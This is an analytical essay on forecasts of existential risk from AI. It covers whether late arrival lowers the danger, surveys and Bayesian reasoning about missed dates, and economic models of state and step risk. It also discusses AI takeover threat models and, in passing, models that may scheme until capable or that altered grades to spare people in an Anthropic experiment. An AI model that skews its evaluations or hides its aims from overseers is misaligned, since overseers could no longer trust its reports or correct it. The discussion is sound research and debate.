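The 7.9% measures conditional risk imperfectly because every premise has the same deadline, 2070. Systems that became feasible in 2068 would have two years to disempower everybody, and a disaster in 2075 wouldn't count. So 7.9% is probably too low for systems that arrive before 2070. It could be too high for systems that arrive in 2090, because there would be 20 more years to work on controlling what AI systems aim for. In setting premise 3 at 40%, Carlsmith allowed that 50 years is already a long time to make progress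 on this.

The estimates are also uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also gives a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Removing the timing premise from it leaves 7%, which at least agrees with the result from the longer version.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Earlier arrival can hardly explain the whole increase, because even certainty that the systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised his earlier estimate only to 7.9%. He seems to have also raised his probabilities for the later premises.

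Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes before 2070, so anyone who overlooks that date will misjudge how worried he is. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out this limit, and that Carlsmith counted only one type of catastrophe, after noticing that the survey's figures were notably higher than his. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure was also lower because it covered only the next 100 years, and he thought AGI had a substantial chance of arriving after that.

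### When the conditional risk changes with the date

Eli Lifland published a forecast in 2022 in which the conditional risk depends on when AGI arrives. As far as he knew, earlier surveys had covered the risk and the date, but not how the risk varies with the date. He thought the risk would be somewhat lower if AGI arrived later, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on the technical problem, and he described his numbers as exploratory.

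The table below gives his figures. The last two columns are calculated from them by moving every arrival one period later, except arrivals after 2060, which stay where they are.

| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Chance of arrival | Adds to total risk | Chance if one period later | Adds to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 1% | 0.6% |
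| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 8% | 4.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 28% | 14% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 63% | 28.35% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 47.35% |

The delay cuts the total risk by about three percentage points, from 50.45% to 47.35%, so about 94% of it remains. The risk by 2040 falls by about three quarters, from 20.85% to 5%, so that figure alone overstates how much danger the delay removes. The delay is also substantial, because Lifland's periods get longer as they go on, and arriving one period later can mean a wait of five years or more than twenty.

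Such a delay would halve the total risk only if the conditional risk halved from each period to the next. Lifland estimated that it would fall by roughly a tenth.

His probabilities for when AI will arrive add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that it never arrives. If he had assigned half of the 38% for arrival after 2060 to AI never arriving, the total risk would have been 41.9% instead of 50.45%. That reduction is nearly three times as large as the one from moving every arrival back by a period. People who expect later arrival to make the world safer would therefore have a stronger case if they could find evidence that AI may never arrive.

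Lifland's own dates have since moved the other way. His 2022 figures imply a median of about 2050, but by April 2026 his median for AGI was about mid-2033. If AGI were certain to come in the 2030s and his old conditional risks still held, the total would be 55%, less than five points higher than in 2022. (This is a calculation from his old numbers, and his present view of the risk may be quite different.)

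### How sceptics spread the risk over time

Many people who give a low estimate of the risk are thinking about this century. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It published the results in 2024 in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group was 11 experts. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

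The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly world output. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The participants also answered a question with a longer horizon and a much wider range of disasters caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

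| When one of these disasters happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' estimate roughly quadrupled when the horizon went from 2100 to a thousand years, while the concerned group's barely rose, so the gap between them shrank from about 27 percentage points to 10. Judging by the medians, nearly two thirds of their disagreement about this century was over when the disaster would come. (The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians of separate answers, which needn't add up.)

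Most of the 250-fold difference between the sceptics' estimates of 0.12% and 30% comes from the definition of catastrophe. Widening the range of disasters, with the horizon still at 2100, raises the figure from 0.12% to 7.6%, a factor of about 60. Lengthening the horizon accounts for the remaining factor of four. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is right if "catastrophe" has the wider meaning, but the thousand-year figures don't include a separate estimate for extinction.

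As Rosenberg and colleagues say, the sceptics spread their risk over the thousand years more evenly than the concerned group does, but it is still far from even. Per century, it is roughly 10 percentage points up to 2100, 12 in the next century and between two and three after that. The sceptics also appear to expect a dangerous period, but one that comes later and lasts longer than the concerned group's.

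The sceptics did not expect AI itself to be especially late. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that powerful AI might not come into wide use. The capability they thought dangerous was therefore some way beyond what most people mean by AGI, so the early arrival of AGI would not by itself refute them.

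A forecast that stops at 2100 can make a delay look like a reduction in risk. In one set of answers, the median sceptic said that if yearly corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would halve, from 0.1% to 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, and that a slowdown made them more confident it wouldn't happen by 2100. Some of the drop of 0.05 percentage points may be risk that was eliminated and some may be risk that moved to the 22nd century, but the answers don't show how much of each there is.

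The study came closest to testing whether early AI is more dangerous when it asked participants how their estimates would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, roughly what one would expect if transformative AI arrived by then. Ten thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2100, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Even in the concerned group, six of the 11 expected lower risk. Some participants reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very capable systems. The exact split means little with 22 people chosen for their disagreement, but evidently neither camp had a settled view on whether an early arrival is a bad sign.

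### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 survey

A survey measuring how experts think the risk depends on timing would ask how likely a catastrophe is if AI arrives at each of several dates, with no cutoff year. The closest recent survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), instead asked a panel in May and June 2026 about the pace of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI has in effect arrived, because it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

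| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If slow progress only postponed the danger, the risk estimate for slow progress should get closer to the estimate for rapid progress as the horizon lengthens. The estimate for rapid progress is more than 12 times the estimate for slow progress in 2030 and five times in 2050, but it is still five times in 2100.

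The experts may think AI is safer when it comes slowly. Or they may think that in the slow world AI might not arrive by 2100, so much of its risk would fall after that date. Late arrival alone doesn't easily explain the whole gap. If AI were equally dangerous in both worlds, a risk of 2% instead of 10% would imply only a one-in-five chance of arrival by 2100 in the slow world, but the same panel's median expert had recently put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 80% across all scenarios.

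That 80% includes the faster worlds, so the figure for the slow world alone must be lower, but probably not as low as 20%. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier account of the panel's work, reports that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance, though a reader disputed whether the answers can be interpreted that way. Using that figure, even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2100 in the faster worlds, an overall 80% would imply a 29% chance of it arriving by then in the slow world. With a more ordinary guess of 60% for the slow world, delay alone would lower the risk by 2100 to 6%, still three times what the experts estimated.

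Their written reasons also suggest that they thought slower AI would be safer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the survey specifies the pace of progress only up to 2030. A world where AI advances slowly until then counts as slow, whether progress jumps in 2035 or stays gradual for the rest of the century.

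## Does a missed date discredit the warning?

People who forecast the wrong date for AI's arrival may also be poor judges of its danger. A late arrival can therefore justify a lower estimate of the danger, even if the delay itself makes nobody safer.

### The case for discounting the warnings

Forecasts of when AI will arrive and estimates of its danger would tend to be wrong together if the same bias distorted both, and selection could be such a bias. People who think AI is both near and deadly have a strong reason to make a career of it, while people who think it distant or harmless will probably find other work. The field will therefore lean towards early dates and high risks even if the evidence for both is poor. The public then hears mostly from the field's boldest members, because a prediction of catastrophe within two years makes a better headline than one of trouble at some point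 this century.

Forecasters may also be relying on models that nobody can test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People have used past events as a guide to extinction by AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Anyone can compare a forecast of AI's speed with new test results every few months, but events have done far less to correct estimates of the danger. If forecasters get even the speed wrong, their estimates of the danger deserve even less trust.

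Then there are incentives. Charities raise money and authors sell books more easily when the disaster is close and total. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, adds that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts lose accuracy quickly as they reach further ahead. (The loss of accuracy counts against confident reassurance as well. If nobody can usefully forecast AI beyond ten years, nobody can forecast that it will be safe.)

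The most awkward case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has probably done more than anyone to spread the fear of AI. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari doesn't dismiss him for it, arguing that a serial doom-monger can still be right and that the rest of us have every incentive to disbelieve him.

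Some people who take the danger seriously have proposed a date for reassessing their view. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in 2025, suggests that they pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. It also offers the guess that the whole approach is at least partly misled, and that slipping timelines will reveal this. After what AI did in mathematics during 2026, 2028 is unlikely to feel like 2025, but the reasoning is sound in principle.

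### A worked example

How much a missed date should count against a warning depends on how much more likely unreliable forecasters were to miss it than reliable ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecasters who warn about AI are reliable. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they are reliable and 2% if they aren't. Her overall estimate is the average, 11%.

She also estimates the chance that AI won't arrive by the date the analysts gave. She puts it at 40% if they are reliable, since reliable analysts can be unlucky, and 80% if they are unreliable and inclined to exaggerate. Then the date passes without AI.

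Out of 100 worlds like hers, the analysts are reliable in 50, and AI is late in 20 of those. They are unreliable in the other 50, and AI is late in 40 of those. AI is late in her world, so hers is one of the 60 worlds where it is late, and the analysts are reliable in only 20 of them. The probability that they are reliable has therefore fallen from a half to a third. Her new estimate of the risk is a third of 20% plus two thirds of 2%, or 8%.

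The table shows this result and what happens under other assumptions.

| What she learns | Chance of lateness if reliable | Chance of lateness if unreliable | Probability that they are reliable | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 80% | 50% | 11% |
| AI is late | 40% | 80% | 33% | 8% |
| AI is on time | 40% | 80% | 75% | 15.5% |
| AI is late, and the date was a median | 50% | 80% | 38% | 8.9% |
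| AI is late, but timing says little about danger | 55% | 60% | 48% | 10.6% |
| AI is late, and timing says nothing about danger | 60% | 60% | 50% | 11% |

So the missed date is evidence, but in the main example it lowers the estimate only from 11% to 8%. The drop is smaller if the date was a median, which even a reliable forecaster misses half the time. A second miss of the same kind would lower the estimate to 5.6% if it were independent of the first, but often it won't be. If a group pushes its date back by two years and misses again, both misses probably come from the same mistake. No number of misses can lower the estimate below 2%, which is what she would believe if she were sure the analysts were unreliable.

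People who cite missed dates rarely mention that, in this example, her estimate must also rise to 15.5% if AI arrives on time. Her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was, must average out to her original estimate. She gave lateness a 60% chance, and 60% of 8% plus 40% of 15.5% is 11%, her original estimate. Carlsmith applies the same rule to people who become much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model comes out. If they can predict that the next model will make them more worried, they should be more worried now.

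The rule applies to sceptics too. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares list errors in the other direction in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website. In 2021, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049, but two years later they expected it in 2033. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that since he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, the least he could do was update. His inference has the same weakness as dismissing a warning because of a missed date, since someone who predicts progress well may not predict danger well.

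There is a little evidence on whether a missed date discredits the warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in the various fields were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters tend to worry less about AI (most of the sceptics in the institute's later study were superforecasters), but their overall record gives no obvious reason to prefer their view of the danger. This is a loose test because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

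As for AI itself, the reader's update isn't due yet, because the median dates that went with *AI 2027* haven't passed.

### How separate are the arguments?

The last two rows of the table describe analysts who get their dates from one body of evidence and their view of the danger from another. These analysts are about as likely to predict too early a date whether they are right or wrong about the danger, so a missed date barely changes her estimate.

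The evidence about when AI will arrive is mostly separate from the evidence about whether it is dangerous. Forecasters get their dates from trends in computing power, from the length of task that AI can handle, and from guesses about how much AI speeds up research. The case for danger concerns how training shapes a system's aims, whether anyone would notice a bad aim, and whether people could stop a system that had one. People's views on the two questions also don't always match, as they would if both came from a general mood of alarm. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that once AI fully automates AI research it will produce three to five years of progress in one. Yet he puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, and thinks that how this acceleration happens matters much more than when. Stuart Russell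 was seriously worried about AI even though he expected it to be a long way off.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim that the danger is separate from its date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die. They give no date. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that they also don't say how people will build it or by what steps it would kill us. They consider these details hard to predict, because small changes in the world could change the answer. When Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

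Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict. Quirk quotes two of their comparisons in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Anyone can predict that you won't win the lottery without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to track its molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Resources for Part II* that an outcome can be more predictable than the route to it when many routes end in the same place.

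That is true of ice cubes, and it shows that a missed date needn't discredit a prediction about the eventual outcome. But people have watched a lot of ice melt, and the odds of a lottery follow from its rules, whereas nobody has seen how a superintelligence behaves. The comparisons show that some predictions are easy calls, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to prove that theirs is one. Yudkowsky himself once wrote, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, that propositions about the future which seem forced "should be relatively rare".

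Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the argument for catastrophe is strong enough. Nobody knows the answers to three questions: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its makers intend, whether an AI with other aims would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In that time, there might be visible accidents and stricter laws, and each generation of AI might help make the next one safer. Even Mowshowitz, who accepts most of the argument, would change "everyone dies" to "everyone probably dies" in his *Book Review*.

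Kraus's question about the years before superintelligence suggests how the date could still matter. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date, but they make their prediction for AI built with roughly today's methods and knowledge. If superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2060, say, engineers may be using different methods and may understand them better. The prediction might then no longer apply, even though the delay would not have shown it to be wrong.

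### The "general factor of doom"

People may not judge claims separately even when the arguments for them are separate. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) begins with a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet, though one might expect them to be more willing to consider other options. Heninger guessed that they had first decided how doomed everything felt and then answered each question to match.

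He suspected the same of people who work on AI safety, and listed nine questions that could be used to check. They include how soon AGI will come, how abrupt the takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it would be to enforce rules on AI research. A few of the answers might reasonably be related, but someone who gives the most pessimistic answer to all nine may be expressing a general mood rather than judging each question separately.

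Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence for this. He spot-checked three pairs of answers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and they didn't look correlated. One closely relevant pair was the probability of human-level AI within ten years and the probability of human extinction because people lose control of it. If a missed date discredits the warnings, one would expect people who give early dates to give higher risks too. But the survey covered machine learning researchers in general, so the pattern could still hold among the people who issue the warnings.

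Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the discussion of Heninger's essay that dates, takeoff speed and risk should be heavily correlated, and was surprised they weren't more so. The world has less time to prepare if AI comes early, and less time to react and correct mistakes if takeoff is fast. Another commenter, leogao, said his answers were correlated because they came from one underlying model of how AI works. He added that many combinations of answers are incoherent, and that people who are good at finding the truth should converge on most of the questions.

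In reply, Richard Korzekwa agreed that the view that current research will tip into AGI by default and with little warning could produce early dates, a fast takeoff and pessimism about controlling the result. But he said it doesn't explain other gloomy beliefs that the same people seem to hold: that small disasters won't change anybody's behaviour at all, that somebody will pour resources into AGI even against a serious effort to prevent it, and that narrower AI systems hardly matter. Kokotajlo largely agreed that these extra beliefs should be only mildly correlated with views on dates and takeoff, and suggested measuring the correlation to see how much bias there is.

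If a mood produced the missed early date, it probably also produced the pessimism about small disasters and regulation, and a reader should discount all of it. If Kokotajlo is right, she can lower her estimate of the danger because the world has had more time, and still trust the rest of his analysis. She shouldn't make both adjustments in full, because the more of the correlation a real link between timing and danger explains, the less is left for a mood to explain.

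### What different failed predictions show

A missed date is mainly evidence against the forecaster's model of AI progress. It provides little evidence about what AI systems will aim for once they are capable enough to be dangerous.

A failed prediction about takeoff bears more directly on the danger than a missed date does. David Sacks alleged such a failure in August 2025. Collier, who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, makes the case more carefully in *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but she writes that it has spent plenty of time there. She thinks this weakens the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they face a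 stronger one.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. In the book's own scenario, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. The reply compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Decades of spaceflight would help us deflect it, but we would still get only one attempt. Both sides seem to have a point, because gradual progress improves the odds on the decisive attempt but doesn't add a second one. A slow takeoff should therefore lower the estimate of the danger, but can't reduce it to zero. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic also makes it too early to call the prediction of a fast takeoff a failure.

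Only predictions about how AI systems behave bear directly on misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange aims that nobody chose. But Collier points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, and that open hostility was extremely rare. When chatbots did harm people, the cause was usually easy to understand: flattery keeps users engaged, which brings in money. This is fairly good evidence that companies can steer the everyday behaviour of today's models.

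Other evidence points towards danger. Kraus notes that chatbots have occasionally encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts, which their makers didn't want. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. In 2026 its writer reported an Anthropic experiment that might count against that objection. Models graded transcripts after being told that a negative grade would bring punishment on whoever had written them. About 74% of their grades were positive, compared with only 3% when the researchers told them that positive grades would bring punishment. The models seem to have changed their grades to spare the people who would be punished. This supports the claim that AI systems pick up aims beyond the task they are given, although the aim here looks like mercy rather than something alien to humans.

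Good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a system too weak to take over has little to gain from trying. *Contra Collier on IABIED* raises the possibility that the first dangerous system will also be the first to put much effort into scheming. If so, we would see mostly well-behaved models now whether or not the danger is real. Still, if catching a model deceiving its overseers would raise someone's estimate of the danger, looking properly and finding no deception should lower it, at least slightly. Collier complains that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that bad signs are counted in its favour while good ones are set aside. The most informative tests would be those in which a system believes it could get away with misbehaving, since a system with good aims should then behave differently from one that is biding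 its time.

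## In formal models, does slower progress lower the total danger?

A missed forecast is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, but the delay could change the danger. Economists and philosophers have modeled how the speed of technological progress affects humanity's chance of survival. In some of these models, slower progress makes catastrophe more likely, contrary to the argument from slow technology. The result depends on whether the danger comes from living with a technology or from inventing it, and on what makes the world safer over time.

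### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Living in a house with faulty wiring carries a state risk, since a fire is more likely over ten years than over one. Step risk comes from going through a change once. An operation under anaesthetic carries a step risk, and postponing it by a year leaves that risk much the same.

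There is always some reason to end a state risk sooner. *State vs. step risk* explains that step risks carry no general presumption for or against delay. For example, a patient awaiting surgery gains by waiting if surgeons are getting better and loses if the illness is getting worse.

The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That label fits the fear that the first superintelligence will seize control, but not every route to catastrophe. If cheap AI could help people make biological weapons, the danger would last until defences caught up, which would make it a state risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also considers a route in which people lose power gradually and the risk accumulates.

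### From hazard to survival

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add up the hazard rate over all the years in question and call the sum X. The chance of survival is then

survival = e^(−X)

where e is about 2.718. If the hazard rate is 1% a year for 20 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 81.9%, so the risk is 18.1%. Multiplying together 20 yearly survival chances of 99% gives almost the same answer, 81.8%. (The formula treats the hazard as acting continuously, which explains the small difference.) X isn't itself a probability and can be greater than 1.

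Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if X is finite. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, X reaches 1 after a thousand years, and the chance of having survived is 37%. After ten thousand years, it is about one in 22,000. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

### Living with dangerous technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to technology as a whole. The catastrophe it considers is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by human activity.

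They start with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist. X is then the sum of each technology level's hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends at that level. If progress is half as fast, the world spends twice as long at every level, so X doubles. For example, an increase in X from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the risk from 18.1% to 33.0%.

This is true even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's. Faster progress would then raise the hazard rate sooner, and people living at the time might well think the speed-up was a mistake. But the world would also get through the dangerous levels sooner. If there is no safe level to reach, X is infinite and a temporary change of speed makes no difference.

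Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

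Their simulation sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill followed by normal progress would add 0.01 to X and lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 points. The delay would roughly make up for this loss if it also made AI just one percentage point less likely to destroy humanity.

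### Inventing dangerous technology

Some technologies are most dangerous while people are creating them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides from January 2025, the examples are a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. For dangers like these, the hazard rate depends on how fast technology is advancing:

hazard rate = h × v^ζ

Here v is the speed of progress and h is how dangerous the inventions are at the current level of technology. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed.

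To find the effect of speed on the total, count by level of technology instead of by year. Crossing a short stretch of technology of length s takes s/v years, so that stretch adds to X

h × v^ζ × s/v = h × s × v^(ζ − 1)

Halving the speed from v to v/2 multiplies the amount each stretch adds to X, and therefore X itself, by 2^(1 − ζ). The table shows the effect if X was 0.2 at the original speed.

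| ζ | Hazard rate at half speed, compared with before | X at half speed | Risk at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.141 | 13.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.283 | 24.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.4 | 33.0% |

The journey takes twice as long in every row, so slowing down lowers the total danger only if it cuts the hazard rate by more than half, which happens when ζ is above 1.

When ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk no matter how many others are under way. Russian roulette works the same way, since five pulls of the trigger are as dangerous over a year as over an hour. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that his model implicitly sets ζ at 1. In such a model, stopping for good at some level can be right because it avoids the risk from later inventions,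 but reaching that level more slowly doesn't lower the total risk.

If ζ is 1.5, inventions are more dangerous together than one after another. This could happen if the same few inspectors had to check all of them, or if companies built each new AI before anyone understood the faults of the last one. If ζ is 0.5, inventions are less dangerous together. For example, if the main danger at a virology laboratory is a break-in, and having two experiments to steal from makes a break-in only a little more likely, then it is safer to run both in one year than to keep the laboratory open for two. If ζ is 0, speed doesn't affect the hazard rate, and the danger is again a pure state risk.

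The model doesn't determine the right value of ζ for AI. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey who thought faster progress was more dangerous were in effect saying that ζ is above 1.

In this model, a late arrival reduces step risk only if the dangerous stages take longer. Suppose companies stopped all work on AI for ten years and then carried on as before. AI would arrive ten years late, but they would go through each stage at the old speed, so the step risk would be the same whatever the value of ζ. If they resumed at twice the old speed and ζ were 1.5, the step risk would rise from 18.1% to 24.6%.

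### When safety improves with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result for state risk. In it the hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a factor x that shrinks as time passes:

hazard rate = A × x, where x = 1/(1 + t)² and t is the number of years from now

The factor x represents policies and tools that make the world safer each year, regardless of how fast technology advances. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster progress. Multiplying the two gives a hazard rate of (1 + t)^(k − 2). The total hazard over all future time is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

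The next table uses a tenth of that hazard rate, to make the results comparable with the earlier ones.

| k | X | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 100% |

Here slower progress is safer, because the world meets each dangerous technology with better safeguards in place. Fast enough progress makes catastrophe certain.

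For AI, the effect of slower progress depends on whether safety improves with time or with the technology. Diplomats may need ten years to agree on a treaty however capable AI is, and mathematicians might work out a theory of control without a powerful AI to study. But if researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by experimenting on them, slower AI progress also slows safety work, and the counterexample no longer applies. Real safety work probably includes both kinds, and how fast it advances is an empirical question that no formal model can settle.

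The counterexample is also closer to what people usually mean when they say AI is late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. It doesn't cover holding back one technology while others advance, and they think that promoting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of research in general. If AI falls behind its forecasts while medicine and computer security keep improving, some of the safeguards will be better when it arrives. (So will some of the other dangerous technologies.)

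### What rich societies spend on safety

To explain why the hazard rate might ever fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for a system to detect pandemics. At first she gives up nothing, because people are poor and need the goods. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so she spends more on safety. As a result, the hazard rate first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one, getting worse as a country industrialises and better once people can afford to clean it up.

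Slower progress delays the period when people are both rich and safe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, in an earlier version of the model, faster growth may make each year more dangerous but reduces the number of dangerous years before people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

Whether the planner can give humanity a chance of surviving forever depends on γ, roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar to people falls when their consumption grows by 1%. If γ is above 1, she can, because the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough. If it is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even with the best policy. The simulation uses 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

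The philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. According to *Summary*, a digest of his argument, that version made consumption the source of the danger, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard rate rises with technology itself unless the planner acts, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his criticism.

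The planner also changes the result for step risk. Once she is spending on safety, a brief slowdown lowers the total only if ζ is above

1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β is the percentage by which the hazard rate falls when society gives up 1% of its consumption. With the simulation's values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. Faster progress puts more inventions under way at once, the planner responds by spending more, and her spending protects against all of them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this advantage. Testing wastewater for new viruses guards against accidents at every laboratory, but each laboratory still has to buy its own safety equipment.

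Before the planner starts spending on safety, the threshold for ζ is still 1. The simulation's first year represents 1949, and she starts spending around year 100, or about 2049. So even on these assumptions, slowing down today would reduce step risk if ζ is above 1. This result deserves limited weight, because the simulated planner spends nothing on safety until then, while real governments already spend something.

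The larger difficulty is that real policy may be nothing like the planner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse the benefit of faster progress, although they say the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy here is far from optimal even for governments that care little about the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* names lack of coordination as one thing that could prevent the spending. AI companies face this problem, since one that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole burden while its rivals share the benefit.

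Trammell and Aschenbrenner also reject using their result to oppose regulation. One of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by leading to strict regulation sooner.

### The safest speed

In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more weight on finding the growth rate that minimizes total risk. They conclude that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post by a business commentator, the safest speed can be finite if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed (ζ above 1), but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

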